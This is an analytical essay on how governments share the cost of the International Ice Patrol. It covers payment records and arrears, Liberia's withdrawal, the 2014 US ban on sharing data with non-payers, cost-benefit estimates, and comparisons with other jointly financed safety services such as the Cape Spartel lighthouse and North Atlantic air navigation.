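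Delays also caused bills to arrive close together. The State Department sent the bills for 1991 and 1992 within about a year of each other, and both seasons had been expensive. Norway, which had owed $209,460 for 1990, now owed more than $1 million for the two years. Armacost warned that a backlog like this could overwhelm the contributors, and was unsure what the department should do if the 1993 bills were ready soon. The cost rules set no interest or penalty for paying late.

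At that time the payments went to the US Treasury, which passed none of the money on to the Coast Guard. Coast Guard officers disagreed about how well the system worked because nobody reported the results to them. Since 2017, under *Title 46* of the U.S. Code, the payments have been credited to the Coast Guard's budget for operations and support. The Coast Guard now has a reason to care whether other countries pay, although it still depends on diplomats to collect the money.

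### Fourteen seasons of bills

An appendix to Armacost's study reproduces a payment "scoresheet" for 1977 to 1992, which lists what each government owed for each season and how much it had paid. A summary table in the study differs from the appendix in five places. The table shows Liberia and Panama paying in full for 1986 and Belgium for 1989, and shows Italy missing its payment for 1988 and Canada for 1989. The appendix shows the opposite in each case and is almost certainly right, because the study's totals for the money collected add up only with the appendix's figures.

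The table below totals the appendix's figures through 1990. The bills for 1991 and 1992 had gone out too recently for a fair comparison.

| Government | Owed for 1977–90 | Paid | Share paid |
|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | $2,332,000 | $2,332,000 | 100% |
| Greece | $3,043,000 | $3,042,000 | 100% |
| Norway | $1,966,000 | $1,962,000 | 100% |
| Italy | $1,312,000 | $905,000 | 69% |
| France | $440,000 | $295,000 | 67% |
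| Liberia | $5,699,000 | $3,799,000 | 67% |
| Spain | $614,000 | $397,000 | 65% |
| Yugoslavia | $432,000 | $228,000 | 53% |
| Panama (from 1979) | $2,173,000 | $671,000 | 31% |
| Israel | $216,000 | $45,000 | 21% |
| All 19 governments other than the United States | $22,652,000 | $17,945,000 | 79% |

Ten governments paid nearly everything they owed: the first three in the table, Canada, Denmark, Finland, Germany, Japan, the Netherlands and Sweden. Some of them still owed about 1% for 1990, probably because officials corrected an arithmetic error after they had paid. Britain owed nothing and was the only foreign government that had already paid for 1992. Its payments for the 16 seasons came to $3.03 million.

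Wealth does not explain who paid. France, Italy and Spain paid about the same proportion of their bills as Liberia did. Between 1979 and 1984, Italy missed four whole bills and part of a fifth, a total of $407,000, and those debts were still listed as unpaid a decade later. It then paid every bill from 1985 to 1991. Belgium and Poland usually paid reliably but had paid nothing for 1989, which looks more like an administrative lapse than a decision to stop contributing.

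The share of their bills that the other governments paid fell from 96% for 1977–80 to 85% for 1981–84 and 68% for 1985–89. Armacost nevertheless expected the Treasury to recover 90–95% of the billed costs in future. Armacost reached that figure by leaving out Liberia, assuming that several late payers would catch up, and counting the American share as money recovered.

### Panama, Israel and Yugoslavia

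Panama's first bill was for 1979. The country paid its 1979 and 1980 bills in full and most of its 1981 bill. It then paid nothing for the 1982 to 1986 seasons, when its ships' share of the cost came to more than $1 million. It started paying again for 1987, covering 20% of that year's bill, 44% of the 1988 bill and 73% of the 1989 bill. It paid almost all of its 1990 bill but only 66% of its 1991 bill.

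Armacost did not know why Panama paid only part of what it owed. Panama paid $110,250 towards the bill for 1988 and exactly twice that towards the bill for 1991, so it may have been paying in fixed instalments without much regard to the amount due. Armacost estimated that Panama paid about two-thirds of its bills on average. That is too high for the whole period, because Panama paid less than a third up to 1990.

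Israel owed much less. Its bills averaged about $15,000, and by 1990 it had left ten unpaid, for a total of about $171,000. It then paid for 1991, and a State Department official told Armacost in February 1995 that Israel had agreed to pay off the whole debt.

Yugoslavia's break-up is only part of the reason for its debts. It had already skipped the bills for 1982, 1984 and 1986, though it paid those for 1983 and 1985. It paid nothing for 1988 or any later season. The State Department did not have the tonnage figures for 1988 until March 1990, when the federation was already in crisis. By 1995 the unpaid bills from 1988 onwards came to $287,000, and it was not clear which of the new states should inherit them.

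### Liberia leaves

For most of this period Liberia paid more than any other foreign government. It paid its bills for 1977 to 1984 in full, a total of $3.3 million, or 30% of what the United States received from other countries for those years. Its payment for 1983 was larger than those of Greece and Norway combined.

For 1985 it paid $477,272 of the $592,823 it owed. It paid nothing for the next five seasons, and in 1991 it formally withdrew from the financing agreement. By then it owed $1.9 million. (The debt should probably have been about $2.2 million, since clerks seem to have recorded most of its 1987 tonnage as Lebanese.)

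Armacost mentions Liberia's political turmoil but gives no official reason for the withdrawal. A civil war began in December 1989, and the bills for 1988 and later seasons reached a government that was fighting for survival or had already collapsed. The war explains the first missed payments less well, because the figures for 1987 were ready nine months before it started, and those for 1986 presumably earlier still. Liberian ships still accounted for more than 22 million tons of traffic in each season from 1988 to 1990, more than any other flag, and an open registry earns fees on its ships.

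Until Liberia withdrew, the United States had to cover whatever Liberia failed to pay. After that, the remaining 19 governments divided Liberia's share among themselves.

If Liberia had still been a member in 1992, it would have owed about $689,000 and the United States about $360,000. If Liberia had not paid, the United States would have had to cover both amounts, or about $1,049,000. Because Liberia had left, the United States owed $454,791, and the other 18 contributors together owed about $595,000 more than if Liberia had stayed. Liberia's departure therefore saved the United States money compared with keeping a member that did not pay, but it raised every remaining contributor's 1992 bill by 26%.

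### Fleets outside the agreement

Between 1987 and 1992, ships from 96 countries used the guarded region, but no more than 20 governments contributed at any one time. The contributors' ships made up 70% of the tonnage in 1990 but only 53% in 1992. Liberia's withdrawal caused most of that drop, but several registers outside the agreement were also growing fast. From 1987 to 1992, Bahamian tonnage rose from 4.9 million to 9.6 million, Cypriot tonnage from 5.1 million to 9.5 million, and Maltese tonnage from about 500,000 to 5.8 million.

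If the Bahamas and Cyprus had joined for 1992, they would have owed about $659,000, a fifth of the total cost. Armacost counted 13 non-contributors with more than a million tons each, including Liberia. If all 13 had joined, the existing contributors' bills would have fallen by 45%, and Greece would have owed $258,000 instead of $467,000.

Armacost says the governments that paid gave a "substantial subsidy" to those that did not. The word "subsidy" is slightly misleading, because warning Bahamian and Cypriot ships added nothing to the cost. Greece would have owed the same if those ships had never crossed the Atlantic, though it would have owed less if the Bahamas and Cyprus had joined.

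The formula also let shipowners shift the cost without intending to. An owner who moved a ship from the Greek to the Cypriot register reduced Greece's bill slightly and raised every other contributor's.

Under the 1956 agreement, the United States had to tell the members when an outsider was benefiting appreciably from the patrol. If none objected, it invited that country to join. Members had a good financial reason not to object, but the outsider had little reason to join. Armacost suggested raising the matter at the review due in 1995. None of the 13 was on the Coast Guard's list of contributors for 2007, although the new formula had made joining cheaper in 2002.

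### Why anyone pays

The Bahamas and Cyprus behaved as free riders, much as the theory of public goods predicts. It is harder to explain why ten governments paid nearly every bill for 14 years.

The size of a bill may not explain who paid. The 19 foreign contributors received 95 bills for 1985 to 1989, and paid 82% of those under $100,000 in full but only 58% of the larger ones. However, Liberia and Panama were responsible for all the large bills that went unpaid or partly paid. Greece, Britain, Norway, Germany and Italy paid all 14 of their large bills, while Israel ignored some of the smallest bills on the list. Small bills are easier for governments to pay, but a debt of $15,000 is also less worthwhile for the State Department to chase.

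Liberia and Panama also have open registries, which accept foreign-owned ships, so their governments had less at stake in a shipwreck than those of Greece or Norway. This cannot be the whole reason they underpaid, since Liberia had no more at stake in the years when it paid in full.

A public good can also survive if one member gains enough from it to provide it even when others do not pay. The United States fits this description. For 1985 to 1989, its shares under the formula came to $904,000, but unpaid bills raised its actual cost to $3.76 million. The patrol still went out every year. The United States' willingness to cover the shortfall explains why the service survived, but it also gave other governments another reason not to pay, because they could see that the United States would continue without their money.

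Concern for reputation better explains why some governments pay regularly. These governments deal with one another constantly on shipping matters, and breaking a signed promise is more embarrassing than never having made one. Most signatories paid most of their bills, while the countries that had not signed paid nothing and seem to have suffered no penalty. Israel cleared its arrears, which also suggests that diplomatic pressure can work. However, it is easy to attribute any payment to reputation after the fact. Routine may matter just as much, because once a bill is in a ministry's budget, paying it takes less effort than explaining why the government has stopped.

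The right to leave may have made governments more willing to join, because they knew they could get out if the cost rose. It mattered little to governments that did not mind staying in arrears. Panama could remain a member while paying less than a third of what it owed, and Liberia withdrew only after years of not paying.

Under the formula that has applied since 2002, a government's departure increases the burden only on the United States and leaves the other contributors' bills unchanged. Khan quotes this formula but argues that a "solidarity factor" keeps governments from leaving, because each departure increases the burden on the rest. Departures did have that effect under the 1956 rule, but Liberia left anyway.

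### The ban on sharing data with non-payers

In December 2014 Congress tried to deny the service to ships from countries that had not paid. Section 80304 of Title 46 of the U.S. Code, in force since 1 January 2017, forbids giving data collected by the Coast Guard's ice patrol to a ship unless the ship is registered in the United States or in a foreign country that made its required payment "for the year preceding the year in which the data is collected".

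Read literally, this rule would have excluded the ships that made up 47% of the tonnage near the ice in 1992. It would also override the patrol's duty under section 80302 to warn ships approaching danger, so a watch officer who saw a Bahamian tanker heading for an iceberg would apparently have to withhold the iceberg's position.

The condition about the preceding year conflicts with the billing schedule. Ships could have received data in 1993 only if their country had paid its 1992 bill. At the pace of billing in the early 1990s, the State Department could not calculate that bill until 1995, so even British ships would have been cut off.

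Khan considers the ban's compatibility with SOLAS highly questionable. He concedes that the treaty does not expressly forbid the ban, so he argues from the treaty's purpose and history. The convention has been about the safety of life at sea since 1914, and seafarers need warnings whether or not their flag state has paid. He adds that SOLAS now requires ships in the region to use the ice patrol, which a captain can hardly do if the United States refuses to provide the information.

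The wording of Regulation 6 supports Khan more than he claims. It describes the patrol's purpose as "informing passing ships" of the extent of the danger, and does not limit this to ships from contributing countries. The ban also punishes some governments for choosing not to contribute, although SOLAS allows that choice.

The best argument for the law is that the United States has the right to end the service altogether, so it can also claim the lesser power to stop warning those who do not pay. A patrol that serves only contributors would still save more lives than no patrol, and the threat of exclusion might bring in enough money to keep it running. Congress also delayed the law's effect by more than two years, longer than the 18 months' notice the treaty requires for ending the service.

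Khan rejects this argument because a right to stop the service does not include a right to discriminate. The treaty's procedure for ending the patrol supports him, because it gives other governments time to arrange a replacement, while a selective ban gives the excluded ships no such protection. The argument for exclusion is stronger against a government that has promised to pay and then defaulted, although a ship's captain and crew have no control over that either.

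The law can also be read narrowly enough to avoid most of the conflict. It restricts giving data "to a vessel", which need not include publishing a chart or broadcasting to everyone. It covers only data that the Coast Guard's patrol collects, and much of the information in the joint warning comes from Canadian and commercial sources. Where the wording allows, American courts prefer to read a statute so that it does not break a treaty. On this reading, the ban might apply only to services for individual ships, such as special charts. It would then be easier to defend but would put hardly any pressure on non-payers.

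### Whether anyone applies it

The Coast Guard does not appear to withhold the regular warning from anyone. The International Ice Patrol says it sent its charts and bulletins to "the maritime community" every day in 2025 and answered individual requests for information. Because the warning is broadcast openly and posted online, a captain from a non-paying country can get it without being asked about the ship's flag.

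The special charts of 2024 are better evidence of whether officials follow the law, because the Ice Patrol made them for particular vessels. One was a submarine from Portugal, which is not on the Coast Guard's list of contributors. This does not quite prove that officials ignore the law, since the law refers to registers of merchant shipping, which do not normally include warships. Taken literally, that wording would exclude the US Navy.

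The ban was still in force in June 2026, according to CustomsMobile's *Limitation on ice patrol data*. It could still be useful as a threat in negotiations, though not a very convincing one while anyone with an internet connection can get the warnings for free. Enforcing it would also endanger ships sailing to and from American ports.

### The contributors today

In July 2026 the Coast Guard's website still had a list of contributors dated 2007. It names 17 governments. Four are outside Europe: the United States, Canada, Panama and Japan. The other 13 are Britain, Norway, Sweden, Denmark, Finland, Poland, Germany, the Netherlands, Belgium, France, Spain, Italy and Greece. The 17 are the 19 contributors of 1992 without Israel and Yugoslavia. Khan also counts 17, but his list, taken from an Ice Patrol report for 2011, leaves out Denmark and has only 16 names. It is therefore unclear whether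 any government has joined or left since 2007.

It is even less clear who is behind on payments. Khan suspected that the 2014 law was a response to free riding and perhaps to unpaid bills, but could not establish whether any contributor was in arrears. The treaty requires the United States to publish the cost of the service and the total tonnage that used it, but not a list of who has paid, so a government can fall behind without much public embarrassment. No table like the one from 1995 seems to have appeared since.

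Congress returned to the subject in 2025, when a House bill and a Senate bill each included a section headed "Receipts; international agreements for ice patrol services". That December, a Coast Guard law passed as part of the annual defence act. The House Transportation and Infrastructure Committee's *Coast Guard Authorization Act of 2025 Section-by-Section* lists no separate section on ice patrol receipts, only technical amendments to the shipping title of the U.S. Code. As of April 2026, other countries' payments still went to the Coast Guard's budget for operations and support, according to PolicyRisk's *International agreements*.

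## What the patrol achieves for its cost

Nobody has ever reported a ship striking an iceberg outside the iceberg limit that the Ice Patrol publishes. Ships have hit many icebergs inside the limit, though, and other improvements at sea also help explain why so few people have died. The warnings probably save shipping more money than they cost even if they prevent no collisions, because captains who did not know where the ice was would have to make longer detours to be safe.

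### The claim and the collision records

Three articles in a 2005 issue of the U.S. Coast Guard's *Proceedings* describe the patrol's safety record differently. A rear admiral wrote that no ship had struck an iceberg outside the patrol's iceberg limit in 92 years. The Ice Patrol's staff wrote that there had been no reported loss of life or property from such a collision near the Grand Banks. Another article made the claim only for ships "heeding" the limit. The staff's version is easier to defend than the admiral's because it would still be true if a ship had scraped a small piece of ice outside the limit and sailed on, or had vanished without anyone learning why.

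Icebergs have continued to damage ships despite the patrol. In the same issue, Brian Hill of Canada's National Research Council compared the patrol's first 90 years with the 90 years before it. The last row of the table follows from his figures.

| On the Grand Banks | Before the patrol | With the patrol |
|---|---|---|
| Collisions with ice | 350 | about 100 |
| Deaths | 3,100 | 13 |
| Deaths per collision | 8.9 | 0.13 |

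Nine of the 13 deaths were on local fishing vessels. The last deaths on a transatlantic ship were in 1928, when the Montrose hit an iceberg and falling ice killed two men on deck.

Some of the later collisions could have been much worse. In April 1993 the Omikronventure L, carrying 21 million gallons of oil, almost twice as much as the Exxon Valdez spilled in Alaska in 1989, struck a growler despite good ice warnings. The ice cracked the hull, but the cargo tanks held. Pritchett's *Economic Value of the International Ice Patrol* reports three collisions inside the limit that year, with serious damage but no deaths. In June 2004 the Solborg hit an iceberg at least 50 feet high off St. John's. Ships bound for some Canadian ports have to cross the limit, so the safety claim never covers their whole voyage.

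The claim also doesn't cover the years when there was no patrol. In May 1945 a westbound convoy of about 70 ships received an order to turn together to avoid icebergs. Four ships struck the ice and about 18 others struck each other. The Ice Patrol had suspended its service, so there was no published limit that the ships could have stayed outside. Ice can also cause accidents without touching a ship, as it did in the collisions between ships in this convoy and when the Exxon Valdez ran aground while trying to avoid small icebergs.

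The worst iceberg disaster since the Titanic happened outside the patrolled area. In January 1959 the Danish ship Hans Hedtoft, on its maiden voyage, struck an iceberg in a blizzard off Cape Farewell, the southern tip of Greenland. All 95 people aboard died, about seven times the number of deaths Hill counts on the Grand Banks in 90 years. Denmark then set up its own ice patrol for Greenland.

### How much of the record is due to the patrol

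In its report on the 2025 season, the International Ice Patrol wrote that it had "successfully prevented iceberg collisions". Whether it did depends on what ships would have done without its warnings, which nobody can observe.

The Coast Guard has its own reasons to think well of the patrol. In early 1912 a presidential commission concluded that other services could do all the work of the Revenue Cutter Service, the Coast Guard's predecessor, for less money. President Taft sent the report to Congress with his approval ten days before the Titanic hit the iceberg. The Ice Patrol's commander recalled in the 2005 issue that the new patrol became one of the main arguments for keeping the service.

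Hill's figures suggest that the patrol deserves more credit for the fall in collisions than for the fall in deaths, because its warnings help ships avoid icebergs but don't help people survive a collision. If the 100 later collisions had been as deadly as the earlier ones, they would have killed almost 900 people instead of 13. The Titanic accounts for nearly half of the earlier deaths, but even without it the average was about 4.5 per collision. Lifeboats for everyone aboard, round-the-clock radio watches, stronger hulls and faster rescue probably explain most of the fall in deaths per collision. Ships also carried fewer people once airliners had replaced passenger ships. The patrol may have contributed indirectly by keeping large passenger ships away from the ice, so that the remaining collisions involved smaller crews.

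Collisions fell by about 70% while traffic grew. The real drop was probably larger, because many early ships disappeared and nobody knows how many of them hit ice. Radar cannot explain the first decades of the decline, since merchant ships did not carry it until after the Second World War, and satellite positioning came later. Changed routes are a stronger alternative explanation. Shipping companies moved their lanes south in 1912, and the loss of the Titanic had just shown captains the danger of speed. These changes came at the same time as the patrol, so we cannot separate their effects by timing alone. Ice conditions may also have played a part. Hill notes that they were getting worse by the 1890s, which makes the period before the patrol look especially dangerous.

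Since 1945 it has been hard to separate the patrol's effect from that of better equipment. Ships inside the published iceberg limit carry much the same radar as ships outside it, and they still hit ice, particularly growlers in heavy seas. Radar is therefore not enough for a ship among icebergs, although it might be enough for one that meets a single large iceberg in open water. Satellite positioning shows captains where their ship is but not where the ice is, so it mostly makes the limit easier to follow. Stronger hulls reduce the damage from collisions but do not prevent them.

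Researchers could get better evidence by comparing collisions per crossing in the war years with those in the years just before and after, though convoys and blackouts would complicate the result. They could also compare accidents off Greenland before and after Denmark began its patrol. The most useful test would probably use the position reports that ships now broadcast. When someone finds an iceberg outside the limit, researchers could use these reports to see how many ships had passed close to it and whether they had turned away in time without a warning. They could also see how many captains change course when the limit moves.

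Waiting for more safe seasons will not settle the matter. The patrol had run for 86 seasons by 2004, excluding the war years. If the chance of a collision outside the limit had been 3.4% each season, there would have been a one in twenty chance that all 86 would pass without one.

Insurers turned out not to use the patrol's warnings, though they might be expected to know what the patrol is worth. *Cost and Operational Effectiveness Analysis for Selected International Ice Patrol Mission Alternatives* (Armacost, 1995) reprints messages from a US Navy contact in London who had asked Lloyd's, the insurance market, about the warnings. The secretary of its underwriters' association canvassed about 20 affiliated organisations and found none that used or monitored the warnings. The contact guessed that insurers relied on ships' radar, or on policies that made the ship responsible for following warnings.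 Their lack of interest is hard to interpret, because the patrol may work so well that insurers can ignore icebergs, or the risk may be small with or without it.

### What the warnings save in detours

Pritchett, who managed the 1995 study for the Coast Guard's research centre, avoided the question of causation by estimating savings in sailing time and leaving out collisions. Pritchett reasoned that, without the Ice Patrol, a careful captain crossing the Atlantic would look up past iceberg positions and sail around the furthest limit on record for that time of year.

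The Ice Patrol published an atlas of its ice limits from 1975 to 1995, divided into two-week periods. Pritchett compared the atlas with the actual limits on two days in 1996 for a container ship sailing from northern Europe to New York. Without the warnings, the ship would have had to sail 160 nautical miles further on 30 June and 332 miles further on 15 July. The July difference was larger because the ice had retreated by then, but had lain much further south in the same fortnight of one earlier year.

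The value of the warnings for one voyage is then:

value = (extra distance ÷ speed) × hourly cost of the ship

Pritchett applied this to American shipping.

| Step | Figure |
|---|---|
| Average extra distance without warnings | 186 nautical miles |
| Extra time at 20 knots | 9.3 hours |
| Cost at $1,000 an hour | $9,300 per voyage |
| American voyages in an ice season | 382 |
| Total saving | $3,552,600 |
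| American share of the 1994 cost | $646,821 |
| Saving per dollar paid | $5.49 |

The 186-mile average is the weakest figure, because Pritchett assumed a spread of distances between 0 and 400 miles instead of measuring them over a season. The number of voyages is also rough, because Pritchett divided gross tonnage, which measures volume, by the weight of cargo a typical ship could carry.

Pritchett concedes that captains might not behave as the study assumes. Cautious captains might keep further south than the ice limit in the worst year on record. Others might follow the median limit, which would cost less but take them through ice in about half of all years. If most captains did that, the warnings would save much less fuel and prevent more collisions. The study also assumes that the historical route is as safe as one guided by the patrol's warnings. Pritchett calls this a weak assumption,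 since icebergs could drift further than any seen in 21 years.

Oceanroutes, a company that advised ships on their routes and used the warnings every day, gave a lower estimate. It passed the ice limits to between 1,200 and 1,500 ships a year. In a 1994 letter that Armacost reprints, it wrote that without them it would have to rely on past ice records and chance reports from ships. The more cautious routes would cost its clients $3–4 million a year, or about $2,500 a voyage. That is about a quarter of Pritchett's figure, but it comes from a company with direct experience of planning such routes.

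The table below shows how much the return depends on these choices. All rows except the first are illustrations. The last row uses 54%, the share of the bill that the United States would have had to cover in 1992 under the present formula.

| Assumption | Value per voyage | Saving per dollar the US pays |
|---|---|---|
| Pritchett's figures | $9,300 | $5.49 |
| Half Pritchett's value | $4,650 | $2.75 |
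| Oceanroutes' estimate | $2,500 | $1.48 |
| Pritchett's value, with the US paying 54% | $9,300 | $1.54 |

The United States gains more than it spends in every row. The benefits could be larger than any shown, because Pritchett left out the extra voyages ships could make in the time saved, and the lives and ships the patrol might save. The admiral who wrote in 2005 estimated the cost of a ship arriving 24 hours late at upwards of $100,000, or more than $4,000 an hour, once the effects on railways, mills and shops are included.

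For shipping as a whole, the warnings need to save very little time to be worthwhile. At Pritchett's ship size, the traffic of 1992 comes to about 4,450 voyages. The patrol cost $4,275,634 in 1994, or about $960 per voyage. At $1,000 an hour, the patrol would pay for itself if it shortened the average crossing by just under an hour.

### The alternatives of 1995

The patrol may be worth its cost and still be more expensive than necessary, so Armacost asked two other organisations what they would charge for the same work. These were the Canadian government's ice service and the National Ice Center, an American government office that charts sea ice.

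| | Management | Searching for ice | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coast Guard | $1,176,000 | $3,393,000 | $4,569,000 |
| Canadian ice service | $859,000 | $1,865,000 | $2,724,000 |
| National Ice Center | $747,000 | $900,000 | $1,647,000 |

The totals make the Coast Guard look more wasteful than it was, because its figures include a 30% administrative charge on all costs. Without that charge, its total would be about $3.5 million, still well above the Canadian bid. The National Ice Center's price was doubtful because the Center planned to hire Canadian aircraft for less than half of what Canada asked in its own bid, and Armacost did not expect that price to hold. With Coast Guard aircraft, the Center's searches would have cost between $2.2 million and $3.1 million.

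Neither bidder stated what proportion of icebergs its searches would find. A cheaper search might miss more small icebergs, so the bids did not prove that anyone could do the same job for less. Armacost found no breakthrough in staffing or management costs, and advised the Coast Guard to ask Canada how well its method would detect ice.

The study also looked for technology that might replace the flights. Canada's first radar satellite, RADARSAT, was about to launch and could cover a strip 500 kilometres wide, but only in 100-metre detail. Its finest mode could pick out objects about 10 metres across, but covered a strip only 45 kilometres wide. Armacost concluded that no existing or planned satellite could replace aircraft, because satellites would still miss small and medium icebergs. The maker of a radar station at Cape Race claimed that it could detect large icebergs 125 nautical miles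 away, but the main stream of icebergs was 200 miles away, and a Canadian check in 1992 found little agreement between the station's reports and what Ice Patrol crews saw. Four Predator drones with a ground station would have cost about $13 million, roughly three years of the patrol's whole budget, and they had no protection against icing.

The best buy was a more modest upgrade, a digital processor for the Coast Guard's existing radar. It would shorten the searches and pay for itself in four and a half years.

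### The cost over time

Few totals for the patrol's cost have been published, and they don't all include the same items. The table gives them in 2025 dollars, adjusted using the US consumer price index. The figures for 1990 and 1991 were calculated from the averages and growth rates in Armacost's study of the bills.

| Season | Cost at the time | In 2025 dollars | What it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
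| 1990 | $1.7 million | $4.2 million | Coast Guard's reported cost |
| 1991 | $3.3 million | $7.8 million | Coast Guard's reported cost |
| 1992 | $3.3 million | $7.6 million | Coast Guard's reported cost |
| 1994 | $3.6 million | $7.8 million | Amount billed to governments |
| 1994 | $4.3 million | $9.3 million | Total operating cost, from Pritchett |
| 1995 | $4.5 million | $9.5 million | Estimate for an extreme ice year, with all overheads |

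The jump in cost after 1990 was mostly due to ice. The 1992 season lasted 203 days, the longest on record when the U.S. Coast Guard reviewed the patrol in 2005. The rise from 1992 to 1995 is harder to interpret because the later figures include more overheads. The two figures for 1994 suggest that the bill shared by contributing governments left out about a sixth of the real cost. Armacost recommended that the Coast Guard check that it was billing for all of the patrol's costs.

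The latest widely available total is the estimate for 1995. The treaty, as quoted by Khan, requires that the yearly accounts "shall be publicly available", but anyone trying to judge the patrol's value today has to work with figures three decades old.

In 1992 the patrol cost 2.3 cents for each gross ton of shipping that passed through the region, or 4.3 cents per gross ton if only the contributors' ships are counted. In 2005 the admiral put the cost at less than 10 cents per gross ton, which is consistent with the 1992 figures but too imprecise to show whether the cost had risen.

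### What satellites change

Flights made up about three-quarters of the patrol's full cost in the 1995 estimate. Armacost and colleagues put them at nearly 85% of the amount billed to governments. A season without flights, like 2025, should therefore be far cheaper. All else being equal, one such season would cut the three-year average used to calculate the bills by about a quarter.

Part of this saving only shifts the cost to the European and Canadian taxpayers who pay for most of the satellites, and to shipping if the limit becomes wider than necessary.

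A rough calculation suggests that a wider limit could easily cancel the saving from ending the flights. In the 1995 estimate, searching from the air cost $3.39 million, or about $760 for each of the 4,450 voyages. At Pritchett's hourly rate, that pays for 46 minutes of sailing, or 15 nautical miles at 20 knots. On a 2,000-mile route that already bends 100 miles south to avoid ice, moving the limit another 60 miles south would add about that distance. If ending the flights moved the limit farther than this for the average ship, shipowners would lose more than governments saved. Costs and traffic have changed since the 1990s, and many ships do not pass near the limit, so the break-even point today could be quite different.

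Satellites also weaken the main assumption in Pritchett's study. A captain in 1996 who lost the Ice Patrol's warnings might have had little more than old records to rely on. Today the Canadian Ice Service could draw a limit from satellite images, as it already does for part of the year, and C-CORE could sell one. A separate American patrol is now worth only what its limit adds to the one somebody else would draw, which is probably much less than 186 miles of sailing per voyage.

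That difference may still be worth paying for. A company would warn only its subscribers, and Canada's government might not want to pay for flights to protect ships that never visit its ports. The Ice Patrol recommends keeping its aircraft until satellites can detect icebergs under 20 metres long as reliably as a crew can. If that happens, most of the work left to pay for will be checking the images and publishing a limit every day, which cost about $1.2 million a year in 1995.

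## Other services that states pay for together

The Ice Patrol is one of several safety services whose cost governments share. In 1865 ten foreign powers took over running a Moroccan lighthouse. Since the 1940s governments have jointly financed air traffic services over the North Atlantic, although airlines now pay most of the bill. Nearly every government owes a yearly contribution to a network that monitors for nuclear tests. The countries around the Indian Ocean share tsunami warnings but have hardly any common budget for them. The air traffic agreements handle free riders best, because an airline owes the charges even if its government never joined.

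### A lighthouse in Morocco

Cape Spartel is at the northwestern tip of Morocco, where ships from the Atlantic turn into the Strait of Gibraltar. Sultan Mohammed IV built a lighthouse there in 1864, a square stone tower 24 metres high, according to Archnet's *Cap Spartel Lighthouse*. Morocco had no fleet, so the light mainly helped foreign ships. A country can often pay for its lighthouses by charging ships when they dock, but many ships that passed Cape Spartel never called at a Moroccan port.

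On 31 May 1865 the sultan signed a convention with Austria, Belgium, Britain, France, Italy, the Netherlands, Portugal, Spain, Sweden and the United States. Morocco kept ownership of the lighthouse, and the foreign powers' representatives in the country ran it. They divided the running costs equally:

bill = yearly running cost ÷ number of foreign powers

Belgium therefore paid as much as Britain, which had by far the larger merchant fleet. The powers accepted this because the sums were tiny. In the early twentieth century, the United States set aside only a few hundred dollars a year for its share. The sultan paid for repairs and promised to contribute on the same terms as the others if Morocco ever acquired a fleet.

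Germany joined the convention in 1878 and Russia in 1899, according to UK Parliament's *Convention between Great Britain, Austria, Belgium, Spain, the United States, France, Italy*. If no power had left, this would have cut each one's share from a tenth to a twelfth. As under the Ice Patrol's 1956 rule, each new member lowered the existing members' shares.

The powers had also promised to keep paying if they went to war with one another. The arrangement survived both world wars and ended only when Morocco took the lighthouse back after its independence in 1956, about ninety years after the convention took effect. The Ice Patrol stopped during both wars, but its cutters, unlike a lighthouse, had other naval uses. The arrangement's long life suggests that most of the powers paid, but only weakly, since a few could easily have covered for the rest.

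### Air traffic services over the North Atlantic

Iceland's air traffic controllers are responsible for a huge area of ocean, and most of the aircraft in it are flying between other countries. Denmark is in a similar position in Greenland. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency, administers two agreements through which the two countries are paid for this work. According to ICAO, governments began sharing such costs in 1946, with weather ships, and adopted the present agreements in 1956. The agreements cover air traffic control, radio communications and weather services, and 25 states are parties. In 2003 the services cost $26.7 million, nearly 80% of it in Iceland.

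Iceland has much stricter obligations than the United States has under Regulation 6. The amended text of ICAO's *Agreement on the Joint Financing of Certain Air Navigation Services in Iceland* (2010) requires it to provide the services without interruption and follow ICAO's technical standards as far as practicable. ICAO's secretary general may inspect the services at any time, and its Council, a body of 36 states, approves the costs. Iceland may charge for 94% of the salaries at its control centre and for no more than 19.5 weather staff. It may add 12% to its direct costs for overheads, compared with the 30% administrative charge in the Coast Guard's 1995 figures.

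Each government has to report its airlines' crossings by 1 May of the following year, whereas the Ice Patrol's tonnage figures have sometimes taken more than two years.

### From governments to airlines

At first the governments paid the shared bill themselves, in proportion to their airlines' flights:

bill = shared cost × (crossings by the state's aircraft ÷ crossings by all the parties' aircraft)

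A flight between Europe and North America counts as one crossing if any part of it passes north of 45°N in the middle of the Atlantic. A flight between Iceland and Europe counts as a third of a crossing, and one between Iceland and the United States as two-thirds. Iceland and Denmark each paid 5% of the cost of their own services. Outsiders used the services without paying, as they did under the Ice Patrol's 1956 formula.

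The governments began charging airlines in 1974 and have since shifted nearly the whole cost to them. Airlines now pay for everything that counts as a service to international civil aviation, including all the air traffic control and 90% of the routine weather observations. Governments still divide the other 10% according to crossings, presumably because weather observations also help people on the ground.

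The charge for air traffic control depends on distance:

charge = (kilometres flown in the airspace ÷ 100) × unit rate

A jet that flies 1,500 kilometres through the airspace without landing pays 15 times the unit rate. Airlines pay for communications and weather services by the crossing. Iceland's charge for a full crossing in 2024 was 5,282 kronur (*International Route Air Navigation Services*, 2024). That is about $38, or 15 cents per passenger on a jet carrying 250. NATS, a British air traffic company, collects the money in pounds (*Denmark/Iceland Charge Rates*).

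All civil aircraft that make a crossing have to pay charges, apart from a few exempt flights, so a government can no longer spare its airlines the cost by staying out of the agreements. The Czech Republic withdrew in 1995 and Slovakia in 1996. Withdrawing would have saved the two governments their share of any costs the charges did not cover, but their airlines would still have owed the charges.

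Iceland can charge airlines for air traffic control without excluding those that don't pay. It could hardly stop keeping a non-paying jet apart from other aircraft, but its controllers know which aircraft are in their airspace, and creditors can find the planes and offices of an airline that ignores its bills. The Ice Patrol does not know who receives its broadcasts, but American and Canadian officials could collect a fee from ships in port. The obstacle is political, because other governments would have to accept two countries charging ships of every flag.

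Some free riding remains. Military aircraft from any state are exempt from the charges, as are flights carrying heads of government on official business. If an airline fails to pay, the shortfall is added to the charges two years later, so the airlines that do pay cover it.

The same correction applies when there are fewer flights than expected. Suppose a service costs 500 million kronur a year and Iceland expects 100,000 crossings, so it charges 5,000 kronur for each. If there are only 80,000, it collects 400 million. Two years later it has to recover that year's 500 million plus the 100 million shortfall, and if traffic is still at 80,000 the charge rises to 7,500 kronur. Airlines then pay 50% more per flight while business is bad. Iceland has to cover the shortfall in the meantime, but it doesn't have to persuade 25 governments to make up the difference.

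Governments can still default on the small part they owe. ICAO passes on to Iceland only the money it receives, and no government has to make up another's missed payment. Iceland can end its agreement at the end of any year by giving notice by 1 January of that year. Other governments can do the same if together they pay at least 10% of the governments' assessments. This gives the larger contributors a power that only the operators have over the Ice Patrol.

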